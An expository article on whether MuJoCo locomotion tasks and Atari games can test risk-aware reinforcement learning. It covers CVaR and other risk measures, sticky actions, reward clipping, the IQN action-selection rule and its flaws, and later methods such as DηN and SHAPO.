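# Continuous-control tasks and Atari games as tests of risk-aware reinforcement learning

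## Return distributions, tail measures and the two test suites

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it reward. The usual aim is the highest average reward. Risk-aware reinforcement learning gives extra weight to bad attempts so that the agent does tolerably even when things go wrong, and it may give up some average reward to achieve this. Researchers motivate this with robotics, healthcare and finance, where one disaster can wipe out the gains of many good days, but they mostly test it on simulated robots that learn to run and on Atari 2600 video games. Researchers first used both sets of tasks to measure average performance. Whether the tasks can also measure control over bad outcomes depends on how researchers quantify those outcomes and where chance can enter the simulations.

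### Returns and their spread

At each time step the agent receives an observation, picks an action, and gets a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions from observations. An episode runs from a start to an end point, such as the end of a game or a robot's fall. The return is the total reward in one episode. This total is often discounted, so that a reward arriving t steps later is multiplied by γ^t, with γ slightly below 1.

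Atari research uses both versions of the return. Agents usually train on the discounted return, while researchers evaluate them on the undiscounted game score. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) explains that they do this because agents trained with discounting tend to reach higher undiscounted scores too. The mismatch is mostly harmless for averages, but it affects tail measures because the worst episodes by discounted return need not be the worst by game score.

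A single policy can produce very different returns from one episode to the next. Suppose that ten episodes under one policy return 100, 98, 97, 95, 94, 93, 92, 90, 40 and −50, with a mean of 74.9, and that a second policy returns exactly 74.9 every time. A risk-neutral algorithm, which maximises only the average return, ranks the two policies equally, but anyone who would bear the consequences of the −50 episode has reason to prefer the second.

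### VaR and CVaR

The quantile at level α, called value at risk (VaR) in finance, is the return below which a fraction α of episodes falls. It marks where the bad tail begins but does not measure how low the returns in that tail are. For example, replacing the −50 above with −5,000 leaves the quantile at 0.2 unchanged.

Conditional value at risk, CVaR, fills that gap by averaging over the whole tail. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, define it for a random return X as

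$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \mathrm{VaR}_\beta(X)\,d\beta .$$

CVaR at level α is the average return over the worst fraction α of episodes. With the ten returns above, CVaR at 0.2 is the mean of 40 and −50, which is −5, and CVaR at 0.1 is −50. The steady policy has a CVaR of 74.9 at every level. When α is 1, CVaR equals the ordinary mean, and as α shrinks towards zero, it approaches the worst possible return.

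A second formula gives the same number by another route. Rockafellar and Uryasev published it in 2000, and Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, use it as their definition:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \max_b \left( b - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\left[(b - X)^+\right] \right),$$

where (b − X)⁺ is the shortfall of the return below a target b, or zero if the return clears the target. Try b = 40 at level 0.2. Only the −50 falls short, by 90, so the average shortfall over ten episodes is 9. Dividing by 0.2 gives 45, and 40 − 45 = −5. A target of 90 gives −5 as well: the shortfalls are 50 and 140, their average over ten episodes is 19, and 90 − 95 = −5. Every target between 40 and 90 does equally well, and targets outside that range do worse.

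That flat stretch reflects an ambiguity, since with ten separate returns either 40 or 90 can serve as the quantile at 0.2. Wang and colleagues take the lower value, and Luo and Delage take the upper one. CVaR is −5 under both conventions, but a popular shorthand for it, "the mean of all returns at or below the VaR", gives the wrong answer when the VaR is 90, because it averages 90, 40 and −50 to get 26.7. At a level of 0.15, the shorthand fails under the lower convention too. It gives −5, while the true CVaR is −20, because the 40 should have only half the weight of the −50. The shorthand is exact only for continuous returns, as Wang and colleagues note. The difference can therefore matter for Atari games, where scores change in whole points.

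### Other measures of risk

Variance is the average squared distance of a return from the mean, about 2,009 in the example. It treats returns above the mean the same as returns equally far below it. Reflecting the ten returns around their mean, which turns the −50 into 199.8, leaves the mean and variance unchanged but raises CVaR at 0.2 from −5 to 50.8. The entropic risk measure, −(1/β) log E(exp(−βX)), applies an exponential to the returns, so low returns affect it more as β grows. A spectral risk measure is a weighted average of all the quantiles, with weights that add up to one and never increase from the worst quantile to the best.

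CVaR is a spectral risk measure with weight 1/α on the worst fraction α of returns and zero on the rest. *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (Moghimi and Ku, 2025) also lists blends of the mean with CVaR. An equal blend at level 0.2 would value the ten returns at 34.95. A blend is attractive because pure CVaR ignores everything above its cut-off, and so gives two policies with equal tails the same value even if one does far better the rest of the time.

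### Static and iterated risk

All of these calculations are static, meaning that they apply the measure once, to the return of the whole episode. An iterated, or dynamic, measure applies again at every step to the rewards still to come. For a risk measure ρ and rewards R₀, R₁, R₂, …, the static value is ρ(R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …), and the iterated value is ρ(R₀ + γρ(R₁ + γρ(R₂ + …))).

Static and iterated CVaR can differ greatly. Suppose a task has two steps and no discounting, and the agent loses 10 points with probability 0.1 at each step, independently. The average return is −2. Static CVaR at 0.1 is −11, because the worst tenth of episodes consists mostly of single penalties. Iterated CVaR is −20, because it assumes the worst tenth of outcomes at the second step and again at the first. With ten steps, static CVaR is about −28, while iterated CVaR is −100, a return that occurs with a probability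 of one in ten billion. A simulated robot's episode can last a thousand steps. A level of 0.1 therefore means something different in each version, and a paper that reports only "CVaR at 0.1" omits which one it used.

Static risk is easier to interpret but awkward to optimise, because the best policy in general depends on what has already happened in the episode. In the formula with the target b, the agent needs to know how much of the target it still has to earn. After a lucky start, little of the target is left, and only outcomes further into the lower tail of the remaining return distribution would miss it. The effective risk level therefore tightens, and the agent becomes more cautious after good fortune, as Moghimi and Ku describe. Bäuerle and Ott showed in 2011 that adding one running total to the observation gives the agent enough information. Many practical algorithms leave it out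 and use a policy that depends only on the current state. Agents with a distributional critic (a network that predicts the whole distribution of future return) often apply the risk measure to that prediction at each step as a shortcut, but this need not maximise either the static or the iterated value.

The standard training method for static CVaR also wastes data. It runs a batch of N episodes and updates the policy using only the worst αN of them. At α = 0.1, nine episodes in ten go unused, including any in which the agent happened to find a better strategy. Luo and Delage call this "blindness to success", a term from Greenberg and colleagues. They also point out that the learning signal vanishes if the worst returns are all equal, which could easily happen in a game where every weak episode ends on zero points.

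CVaR is also relevant to tests with altered physics. Chow and colleagues proved in 2015 that the CVaR of the return equals the average return under the most harmful change to the environment's transition probabilities within a certain set. To that extent, caution about bad luck is mathematically equivalent to robustness to a wrong model of the world. But the equality holds only for that set of changes, and a heavier robot or a slippery floor may fall outside it.

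### The MuJoCo tasks

MuJoCo, short for Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact, is a physics engine. Agents usually interact with it through the software library that *Gymnasium* (2024) introduced. The library builds on the older OpenAI Gym and provides a standard interface through which the agent sends an action and receives an observation and a reward. The Farama Foundation's *MuJoCo* overview lists eleven tasks, from balancing a pole to making a humanoid stand up. Papers on risk often use the running tasks, which feature the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d, the four-legged Ant, and HalfCheetah, a two-dimensional cat with two legs.

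According to the Farama Foundation's *Hopper* page, the agent receives 11 numbers that give the height of the torso, the angles of the torso and joints, and the corresponding velocities. It then applies three torques between −1 and 1, to the thigh, leg and foot. The reward at each step is one point for staying upright plus the forward speed, minus a small penalty for large torques. The episode stops after 1,000 steps, or earlier if the torso sinks to a height of 0.7 or tilts by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees).

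Under this reward, a Hopper that moves at two metres per second receives close to 3 points per step, or about 3,000 in a full episode. If it falls after 100 steps, it receives about 300. The reward has no term for damage, and a fall only stops the robot from collecting more points. The lower tail of Hopper's return therefore largely reflects how early the robot fell.

HalfCheetah has 17 observations, six torques, and a reward made up of forward speed minus a penalty for effort. The Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* page specifies that episodes never end early, so a cheetah that lands on its back keeps collecting rewards until step 1,000. A low return means slow or backward running, so the same CVaR figure indicates a different kind of failure than it does in Hopper.

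MuJoCo's *Simulation* documentation states that its simulations are deterministic, so the same state and the same torques lead to the same next state. In an unmodified task, only the starting state varies. Hopper begins with its positions and velocities shifted by up to 0.005 either way, and HalfCheetah with larger shifts, on a scale of 0.1. Even small shifts can have large effects, since many physical systems amplify tiny differences exponentially, but a policy that corrects itself well will damp them out. For an agent whose own choices are not random, the spread of returns is therefore a fair but narrow test of stability, because it depends on how well the agent's gait absorbs a slightly different starting state.

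The Farama Foundation warns that results for Ant and the humanoid tasks are not comparable between versions 3 and 4 of the software, and that version 5 made many other changes. An improvement in a tail measure from one paper to another may therefore come partly from a difference in simulators.

### The Arcade Learning Environment

The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), which Bellemare and colleagues released in 2013, lets a learning agent play dozens of Atari games. According to the Farama Foundation's *Environments* page, the agent receives either the 210-by-160-pixel screen or the 128 bytes of the console's memory, and picks from up to 18 joystick actions, which combine eight directions with the fire button and include doing nothing.

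Atari's discrete actions have divided the field. Farebrother and Castro (2024) observe in *CALE* that researchers have tended to use the ALE for Q-learning agents, which score each available action and take the best, and have mostly used MuJoCo and similar suites for agents that adjust a policy directly. Risk-aware methods are split in the same way, so those that work well on Atari have often not been tested on robot control, and vice versa.

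Rewards are changes in the game score. According to the Farama Foundation's pages on the games, the agent in Pong gains points when the ball passes the opponent's paddle and loses points when it passes its own, while in Breakout the value of a brick depends on its colour. An episode usually ends when the player loses the last life. Machado and colleagues caution that the score is an imperfect measure even of ordinary skill, since an agent can accumulate points by repeatedly collecting small rewards while ignoring the aim of the game.

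Many Atari agents do not train on the actual game score. Mnih and colleagues trained the deep Q-network (DQN), the first program to reach human-level play across a large share of these games, with every reward replaced by −1, 0 or 1 according to its sign. Bricks worth different numbers of points therefore give the same reward. A distributional critic trained on these clipped rewards predicts the distribution of the clipped return, so an agent that is careful about the tail of that distribution is only indirectly careful about the score.

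### Randomness in the games, and sticky actions

In the original ALE, each game always began in the same state, and the same sequence of actions always led to the same result. Machado and colleagues exploited this with a program called the Brute, which ignores the screen and searches for a good sequence of actions to memorise. In Asterix it averaged 6,909 points, against 3,501 for DQN.

One early remedy was the random no-op start, in which the agent has to do nothing for a random number of steps, from zero up to a limit, before play begins. This randomises only the opening. It has no effect in Freeway, and programs like the Brute still do well in other games. With a common limit of 30, an agent that always acts the same way on the same screen can produce at most 31 different episodes per game. CVaR at 0.1 would then summarise about three of them, however many episodes the researcher records.

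Sticky actions go further. Machado and colleagues proposed them in the same work, whose journal version appeared in 2018. At each frame the emulator ignores the agent's new choice with probability ς and repeats the previous action:

$$A_t = \begin{cases} a & \text{with probability } 1-\varsigma,\\ a_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma. \end{cases}$$

The recommended ς is 0.25, the highest value at which human testers noticed no lag, according to the Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications* page. Most agents hold each choice for four frames, so the previous action persists through all four about once in 256 decisions. In many games this does no harm. In Q\*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid, one unwanted hop can mean falling off the edge and losing a life.

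Sticky actions are good at exposing memorisation. Under them, the Brute's average score fell from 6,909 to 308 in Asterix and from 1,432 to 148 in Space Invaders, while DQN's changed little (from 3,501 to 3,123 and from 673 to 687). *Dopamine* (2018), which presents a software framework for such experiments, reports that sticky actions typically lower scores somewhat but don't change the ranking of the two agents it compares. They are a mild source of risk by design, because Machado and colleagues wanted noise that would not make the games harder for an agent that reacts to what it sees.

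A given study may not have used sticky actions. The Farama Foundation sets the repeat probability to 25% in version 5 of the environments and to zero in the "NoFrameskip-v4" variant, which it describes as the most popular. Two papers may therefore both report the lower tail of returns on Breakout when only one had any chance events after the first second of play.

### The agent's own randomness, and its ignorance

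Some of the spread in returns can come from the policy itself. Many MuJoCo agents sample each torque from a probability distribution, and Atari agents commonly take an occasional random action to explore. If this randomness continues during testing, it widens the distribution of returns, and an agent can improve its tail merely by acting less randomly. Moghimi and Ku treat a policy's randomness as a drawback for risk-averse control and build deterministic versions of their algorithms partly for this reason. When a paper reports a better CVaR, it is worth checking whether the compared agents had the same amount of action noise.

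A model's uncertainty about its own estimates, called epistemic uncertainty, is different from the randomness of the returns, called aleatoric uncertainty. The policy that returns 74.9 every time has no spread in its returns, but a critic trained on three episodes might still predict 60 or 90, and more data would correct it. No amount of data would remove the occasional −50 from the other policy's returns. CVaR of the return concerns only aleatoric uncertainty. The two kinds of uncertainty are easy to confuse in offline learning, where the agent has a fixed dataset and cannot try anything out, because an algorithm that avoids unfamiliar actions looks cautious whether or not it has learned anything about the tail. Researchers' estimates of CVaR from a limited number of episodes also have epistemic uncertainty, since at level 0.1 a hundred episodes leave only ten in the tail.

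Since the unmodified tasks hold so little bad luck, researchers have added some, in four main ways:

- They subtract a large penalty at random when a robot moves too fast or tilts too far.
- They mark off a region where the reward is noisy, so that entering it is a gamble.
- They change the physics between training and testing, for instance by making the robot's body heavier.
- They disturb the joint readings or pixels that reach the agent, while the true state of the simulation stays as it was.

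## Risk-averse action choice on six Atari games

The best-known test of risk aversion on Atari comes from *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2018), which changed how the agent uses its predictions to choose actions but left the games unchanged. Many later risk-aware agents choose actions by the same rule, so its faults matter well beyond the six games in that test.

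### From predicted quantiles to a cautious action

DQN's network receives the screen and outputs one number per joystick action, an estimate of the average return that follows. An implicit quantile network (IQN) also receives a fraction τ between 0 and 1, and estimates the return at that quantile for each action. With τ at 0.5, this is the predicted median, and with τ at 0.05, it is the return the agent should fall short of only one time in twenty. QR-DQN, an earlier agent, estimates returns at a fixed set of quantiles instead.

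IQN uses DQN's image layers to turn the screen into a list of features. It also computes cos(πiτ) for i from 0 to 63, and a learned layer turns these 64 values into a second list of the same length as the first. The network multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and its last layers convert the product into one return per action.

Training works on recorded steps, each with a screen x, an action a, a reward r and the next screen x′. The algorithm draws two random fractions, τ and τ′, and computes the error

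$$\delta = r + \gamma Z_{\tau'}(x', a^*) - Z_\tau(x, a),$$

where Z_τ(x, a) is the predicted return at quantile τ and a\* is the action the agent would choose next. It then penalises the error unevenly. For τ = 0.1, a prediction that is too high costs nine times as much as one that is too low by the same amount, so the estimate settles where about one target in ten lies below it. Small errors get a squared penalty to keep training smooth, which means the outputs are only approximately quantiles.

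To act, the agent draws 32 fractions, averages the predicted returns for each action, and takes the action with the highest average. If it draws the fractions evenly between 0 and 1, this average estimates the mean, and the agent is risk-neutral. To make it sensitive to risk, Dabney and colleagues pass each fraction through a distortion function β first, so that the value of an action becomes

$$Q_\beta(x,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim U(0,1)}\left[ Z_{\beta(\tau)}(x,a) \right].$$

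For CVaR at level α, the distortion is β(τ) = ατ, which is the same as drawing fractions uniformly between 0 and α. In the earlier example of ten returns, with α = 0.2, half the draws land in the lowest tenth and give −50, and the other half land in the next tenth and give 40. The average is −5, the same CVaR computed before.

The distortion affects both the action the agent takes in the game and the action a\* in the training target. The fractions τ′ in the target still cover the whole range, so the network keeps learning the full distribution of returns, including the upper end, for a policy that always picks the action with the best estimated lower tail. Agents with different distortions also encounter different situations and train on different data, so it is hard to attribute a difference in score to caution alone.

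### What the six-game experiment measured

The six games were Asterix, Assault, Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man, Q\*bert and Space Invaders, which Dabney and colleagues had already used to choose the network's design. They then compared the risk-neutral agent with agents that used various distortions. Two distortions were risk-averse, and CVaR(0.1) was the more cautious. Another was a curve from psychology, with its parameter set at 0.71, that models how people misjudge probabilities. It gives less weight to both ends of the distribution.

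They also tried a formula by Wang, β(τ) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(τ) + η), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A negative η makes the agent risk-averse and a positive one makes it risk-seeking. At η = 1.5, τ = 0.5 becomes 0.93, so the agent chooses actions mostly by their best outcomes. Unlike CVaR, this formula gives some weight to every part of the distribution.

On Asterix and Assault, both risk-averse settings clearly beat the risk-neutral agent, but CVaR(0.1) did somewhat worse on Q\*bert and Space Invaders. The psychological curve scored almost the same as risk-neutral play, and the risk-seeking setting did significantly worse on three of the six games. Dabney and colleagues write that the differences in behaviour did not always match their expectations. For example, they had expected risk-seeking agents to explore more.

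All of these scores are averages, reported "under the usual, risk-neutral, evaluation criterion". The experiment shows that an agent trained to emphasise the lower tail of its returns sometimes gets a higher mean score. It does not include any measure of the lower tail of the scores, such as a quantile or CVaR.

The gains are odd if we read them as the effect of risk aversion, because by definition no policy has a higher average return than the best risk-neutral one. If a cautious agent has a higher average score, then either the risk-neutral agent had not found its own optimum, or the quantity it trained on differs from the score. Either way, the gain on Asterix is evidence about learning. The losses on Q\*bert and Space Invaders are closer to what a working risk-averse agent should produce, since it gives up some average return to do better in its bad episodes. But a badly trained agent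 would also produce these losses, and we could tell the two apart only with the missing tail scores.

Dabney and colleagues do not settle what caused the gains, but one of their suggestions is that risk aversion acts as a rule of thumb for staying alive longer, which brings more points in many games. A simple example shows why this is plausible. Suppose that one action gives a return of 10 for certain, while another gives 10.1 but kills the player 2% of the time, for a return of 0. The averages are 10 and about 9.9, a difference that errors in the network's estimates could easily hide. CVaR at 0.1 is 10 for the first action and 8.08 for the second, because deaths make up a fifth of the worst tenth of outcomes, so the gap is about nineteen times as wide. An agent that chooses by CVaR would avoid the deadly action more reliably and score more on average, provided that its estimate of the tail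 is not much worse than its estimate of the mean.

One could test the survival explanation by recording how long the agents live, or by giving a risk-neutral agent a small penalty for each death and seeing whether it catches up. Without such a test, the cautious agent's advantage on two games could also come from the different data it collected.

### The 57-game results

IQN's best-known scores come from a separate experiment, in which a risk-neutral agent played 57 games. Dabney and colleagues expressed each score as a percentage, with random play at 0 and a human reference player at 100. IQN's median across the games was 218%, against 193% for QR-DQN, 79% for DQN and 230% for Rainbow, an agent that combines a distributional critic with several other improvements. IQN's mean was 1,019%, against 864% for QR-DQN. Learning a distribution helped these agents, but they used only its mean to choose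 actions, so the scores are not evidence for risk-averse control.

The same experiment includes the "human gap", the average shortfall below human level, max(1 − score, 0), where 1 stands for human play. IQN's gap was 0.141 and Rainbow's 0.144. The formula resembles the shortfall inside CVaR, but the human gap is an average over games and uses only the agent's mean score in each. A game in which the agent usually scores well but occasionally scores very badly therefore adds nothing to the gap as long as the mean stays above the human one.

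Averages can also hide how uneven Atari scores are. In the table of raw scores from single training runs, QR-DQN scores 572,510 on Q\*bert and IQN scores 25,750, compared with a human reference of 13,455. On Breakout the two agents are nearly level, at 742 and 734. When scores are as spread out as on Q\*bert, a few very high-scoring episodes could raise the mean by more than any number of very low-scoring ones could lower it, because scores in most Atari games cannot fall far below zero.

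These games also have little randomness. The episodes in the 57-game table began with up to 30 idle steps, and the agent made occasional random moves. IQN adds some randomness because it uses 32 random fractions for each estimate, so its estimates vary slightly. The paper's description of its tests does not include sticky actions.

### What clipped rewards and lost lives hide

The IQN paper does not mention clipping rewards to −1, 0 or 1 and refers readers to the QR-DQN paper for its remaining settings. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) call clipping standard preprocessing in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, so the IQN agents very probably trained with it.

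Clipping rewards can reverse how episodes rank by score. In Ms. Pac-Man, an ordinary pellet is worth 10 points and a ghost at least 200. An agent that eats 100 pellets scores 1,000 points, and its clipped rewards add up to 100. An agent that eats 60 pellets and four ghosts scores at least 1,400 points, but its clipped rewards add up to 64. A critic trained on clipped rewards would place the second episode further down the lower tail, even though its score is higher.

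Clipping is an even bigger problem for a study of rare disasters when it is applied to penalties, because a loss of 1,000 points in one step and a loss of a single point both become −1. The agent can learn that an action occasionally has a bad result, but not how bad the result is. Before learning begins, clipping has therefore discarded most of what CVaR adds to a plain quantile.

Whether losing a life ends a training episode matters as much. It did in the original DQN, while Machado and colleagues recommend ending the episode only when the game is over. Under the DQN rule, the critic learns the distribution of returns for one life, and its lower tail differs from that of a whole game. The IQN paper does not specify which rule it followed.

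Suppose a game has three lives, and each independently earns 100 points with probability 0.9 and nothing otherwise. CVaR at 0.1 is zero for a single life but 171 for the whole game, against a mean of 270, because two lives still score in most of the worst tenth of games. An agent trained life by life is therefore cautious about losing the points from one life, even though the other two would usually still score.

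The rule also bears on the survival explanation, because survival is a much more natural by-product of risk aversion under the DQN rule. If a lost life ends the episode, the training target excludes all later rewards, so death falls at the bottom of the predicted distribution, where CVaR gives it great weight. If play continues with the next life, the same death may only interrupt play briefly.

### Why the best tail at each step can spoil the whole

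The rule for choosing actions is flawed even with raw scores and complete games. In *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies*, Lim and Malik (2022) proved that choosing the action with the best CVaR at every state does not always maximise the CVaR of the whole return.

We can show this with a two-round game whose numbers satisfy the conditions of their proof. In the first round the agent has no choice and receives 10 points with probability 0.7 and nothing with probability 0.3. In the second round it can take the same gamble again or accept 1 point for certain. We want the highest CVaR at 0.2.

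An agent that follows the IQN rule considers only future returns. In the second round, the gamble fails 30% of the time, so the worst fifth of its outcomes are all zero and its CVaR is 0. The certain point has a CVaR of 1, so the agent takes it. Over the whole game, the agent scores 1 point 30% of the time and 11 points otherwise, for a CVaR of 1 and a mean of 8.

An agent that always gambles scores zero only 9% of the time, since both rounds must fail. It scores 10 points 42% of the time and 20 points 49% of the time, for a mean of 14. The worst 20% of its games are the 9% that score zero plus another 11% that score 10, so its CVaR is 0.11 × 10 / 0.2 = 5.5. Compared with always gambling, the rule meant to protect the lower tail makes both the CVaR and the mean much worse.

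Lim and Malik use another small task to show that the IQN rule does not maximise iterated CVaR. The agent chooses between 1 certain point and a gamble that pays 10 points unless two independent misfortunes occur in succession, each with probability 0.3. Iterated CVaR at 0.2 values the gamble at zero, because the worst 20% of outcomes at each step are all misfortunes. The IQN rule uses the full distribution of returns, which has a 9% chance of nothing. This gives the gamble a CVaR of 5.5, so the agent takes it. In general, then, the rule maximises neither version of CVaR, and it is hard to say what an agent using it optimises.

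In a third task, the agent makes three independent choices in a row between two actions. One has a mean reward of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the other has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4. Good and bad luck partly cancel over three steps, so always taking the riskier action is the best fixed plan for any CVaR level above about 0.63. But the IQN rule ignores the rewards already collected, so at the last step it chooses the safer action for any level below about 0.83. Between those two levels, the rule is too cautious. Atari games consist of thousands of small choices, so the same error probably occurs there, although its size in any particular game is unknown.

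### Carrying the accumulated reward

The remedy is to track Bäuerle and Ott's running total. Lim and Malik express this total as a threshold s, the return the agent still needs. After each reward r, the threshold becomes (s − r)/γ. The agent then picks the action with the smallest expected shortfall below s.

In the two-round game, the right starting threshold is 10, the 0.2 quantile of the return when the agent always gambles. If the first round gives nothing, the agent still needs 10. Accepting the certain point would leave it 9 short, while gambling would leave it 10 short with probability 0.3, an expected shortfall of 3, so it gambles. If the first round gives 10 points, the threshold drops to zero and either action meets it. The formula from the previous section then gives 10 − (0.3 × 3)/0.2 = 5.5.

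Training directly on this enlarged problem is slow. The agent gets no signal until the end of the episode, when the shortfall is known, and it may have to experience the same situation under many thresholds. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) still treats this sparse signal as an unsolved weakness of Bäuerle and Ott's approach.

Lim and Malik simplified the problem by having their agent keep a single distribution for each state and action, whatever the threshold, and use the threshold only to select actions. They showed that the correct distribution is a fixed point of their training rule if the best policy does not depend on past rewards and some further conditions hold, but they left open whether training converges to it. *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (2023) criticises this gap, and adds that the method handles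 only CVaR and takes its threshold from a learned, and therefore imperfect, distribution.

Lim and Malik also tested the shortcut on Asterix, one of the two games where Dabney and colleagues had seen clear gains. They used the IQN network and compared three agents: a risk-neutral one, one that followed the IQN rule for CVaR at 0.25, and their own. They trained each agent three times for 30 million steps and tested each run on 100 episodes. This time they plotted the distribution of returns.

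Their own agent had the most concentrated returns and, overall, the best CVaR. The agent with the IQN rule had more concentrated returns than the risk-neutral one, but a worse mean and CVaR. Judged by variance alone, it would have looked like an improvement.

This does not flatly contradict the earlier gain on Asterix, since Lim and Malik used a milder risk level and a different measure. They also caution that longer training could change the outcome, and three training runs are few. Their experiment is still the more relevant of the two for judging lower-tail performance, because it measured the lower tail and found that the popular rule failed.

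They discounted the plotted returns by 0.99 per step. A reward counts for 37% of its value after 100 steps and less than 1% after 500, so a death late in a long game hardly affects the return or the tail of its distribution. The plotted returns range from roughly 100 to 500, but clipped rewards discounted at this rate can never add up to more than 100, so the test must have counted actual game points. If the agents trained on clipped rewards, as is usual, they learned to control the tail of the clipped return but were evaluated on returns computed from game points.

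Lim and Malik also tested the method outside Atari, on deciding when to exercise a stock option. They trained on prices of ten large American companies from 2005 to 2015 and tested on prices from 2016 to 2019. Their agent had a higher CVaR than the agent using the IQN rule across a range of levels, and the gaps were largest at low levels. Learning cannot remove the randomness in daily price moves, so this task suits CVaR better than an almost deterministic video game does.

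### DηN, and Atari experiments since 2025

Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, developed the running total into a more general theory. They call the running total the stock, and it equals Lim and Malik's threshold with the sign reversed. Their agent, DηN, is QR-DQN with the stock as an extra input, so unlike Lim and Malik's agent it can learn a separate distribution for each level of accumulated reward. For CVaR, it chooses actions by their expected shortfall. Because it trains with many starting stocks, one trained agent can act at any risk level if the user picks the matching starting stock.

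DηN was tested with CVaR in a four-by-four gridworld. One corner has a safe exit worth 1 point, and another has an exit worth 3 points that the agent can reach only by crossing a cell that deducts 2 points half the time. Over 30 training runs with 200 test episodes each, DηN mostly took the safe exit at low CVaR levels and headed for the richer one more often as the level rose towards 1, which is risk-neutral.

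The agent therefore responded to the risk setting in the right direction. But this is a weak test of protection from harm, because the risky route is hardly dangerous. If the agent incurs the penalty once, it ends with 3 − 2 = 1 point, the same as at the safe exit. With the discount of 0.997 per step, the safe route is better by less than 0.01. Avoiding the gamble is correct at a low CVaR level, but it barely improves CVaR.

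More seriously, DηN sometimes finished with zero in this sixteen-cell world, which is worse than either exit at every risk level. Ávila Pires and colleagues trace this to errors in the learned distribution, which the agent uses to select its starting stock. A slight error can make every action appear free of shortfall, so the agent moves at random. Meanwhile, division by γ at each step increases the magnitude of the stock, which often starts out negative, until no future reward could make up for it and the agent's choices no longer matter.

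On Atari, DηN was tested only on Pong, where it was trained to come as close as possible to a desired return rather than to optimise CVaR. Overshooting and undershooting were penalised equally. If the desired return is −2, for example, the agent has to lose points on purpose. Episodes were cut from 30 minutes to 25 seconds because discounting gave later points too little influence, and the experiment was repeated in 12 training runs.

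For targets of 2, 1, 0, −1, −2 and −4, the average returns were 1.90, 0.88, −0.23, −1.03, −2.06 and −3.97. For a target of 4, the agent averaged only 2.26. The researchers think this was probably because its training data contained too few useful examples of such high returns. The experiment relied on a technique they call stock editing. Because Pong behaves the same way whatever the agent has scored so far, they could relabel each recorded step with other stocks and reuse it for training. This addresses much of the inefficiency that had worried Lim and Malik. It makes tail control on Atari look more feasible, but the Pong scores don't measure lower-tail performance.

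Moghimi, Coache and Ku extended the stock to other ways of discounting future rewards. They applied risk measures to small problems such as wealth management, but their Atari agent was risk-neutral. *Quantile Geometry Regularization for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a more robust version of IQN with the original on nine Atari games and finds that the robust version performs better on most of them. It uses a CVaR distortion in a separate navigation task.

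Searches found no Atari experiments from 2025 or 2026 that report lower-tail scores, although they may have missed some. Recent tests of tail control have tended to use tasks that researchers built or altered for the purpose. *Actor-Critic Algorithm for Dynamic Expectile and CVaR* (2026) modifies a maze, a cliff walk, a lunar landing and a pendulum so that risk-averse behaviour is easy to recognise. *Beyond Expected Values* (2026) uses five tasks in which the action with the best mean differs from the action with the best CVaR, and it measures CVaR and counts catastrophes such as bankruptcies and falls from a cliff. Dabney and colleagues did not show that these two actions differ in any of their six games. If the actions are the same, a better lower tail may only mean that the agent plays better.

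## Locomotion tasks without added risk

A running robot in MuJoCo can have bad episodes even without added penalties, because it can fall. In Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, a fall ends the episode, while HalfCheetah episodes never end early. Some of the ordinary tasks therefore have a lower tail of returns, but it is less clear whether an agent can improve that tail except by running better.

### What a fall costs

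Under Hopper's reward, the gait with the highest mean return can differ from the gait with the highest CVaR. Suppose one gait moves at 2 metres per second and never falls. If we ignore the small torque penalty, it returns 3,000 in every episode. Another gait moves at 2.2 metres per second but falls at a random moment in one episode out of ten. It returns 3,200 when it stays up and about 1,600 on average when it falls, for a mean of 3,040. A risk-neutral agent should choose the faster gait, but an agent that maximises CVaR at 0.1 should choose the slower one, because the faster gait's CVaR is only 1,600.

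A third gait that reaches 2.2 metres per second without falling would beat both, and ordinary training already favours it because falls also lower the mean. Better balance alone can therefore improve the tail. The possible loss is also limited, because a Hopper that falls immediately ends up with a return near zero, which is worse than a good episode by about that good episode's return.

Training on discounted returns removes most of this loss from the return measured at the start of an episode. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the worst tenth of the faster gait's episodes return 288 on average, against 300 for the slower gait. That is a gap of 4%, compared with 47% without discounting. A critic's predictions just before a fall would still reflect the loss, but by then the robot may be unable to recover.

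### A comparison of robots that can and cannot fall

If falls create the tail, a method that guards against bad outcomes should help on Ant and Walker2d and do little on HalfCheetah. *SHAPO* (Mani, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) tests this in an appendix. Its method is based on proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that adjusts the policy directly in small steps. The method changes where PPO computes its gradient, which is the direction in which to adjust the network's parameters.

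SHAPO computes the ordinary gradient and takes a small trial step in the opposite direction, to a nearby policy that should perform worse. It computes a second gradient there and applies it to the original policy. Mani and colleagues interpret the trial step as pessimism about the policy's parameters, which the agent has learned from limited data. On this reading, the step addresses epistemic uncertainty, whereas CVaR of the return addresses chance variation in outcomes.

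The change mainly affects rare actions. In a simplified case, the policy draws actions from a normal distribution and the trial step is 0.1 standard deviations long. For actions three standard deviations from the mean, the formula gives a push away from bad actions that is about 30% stronger than usual and a pull towards good actions that is about 24% weaker. For actions one standard deviation from the mean, both change by about 1%.

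The appendix compares PPO with and without SHAPO on the three tasks, using the standard rewards. On Ant and Walker2d, agents trained with SHAPO fell less and learned faster. On HalfCheetah, SHAPO helped little, which Mani and colleagues attribute to the lack of a distinct lower tail in that task's returns.

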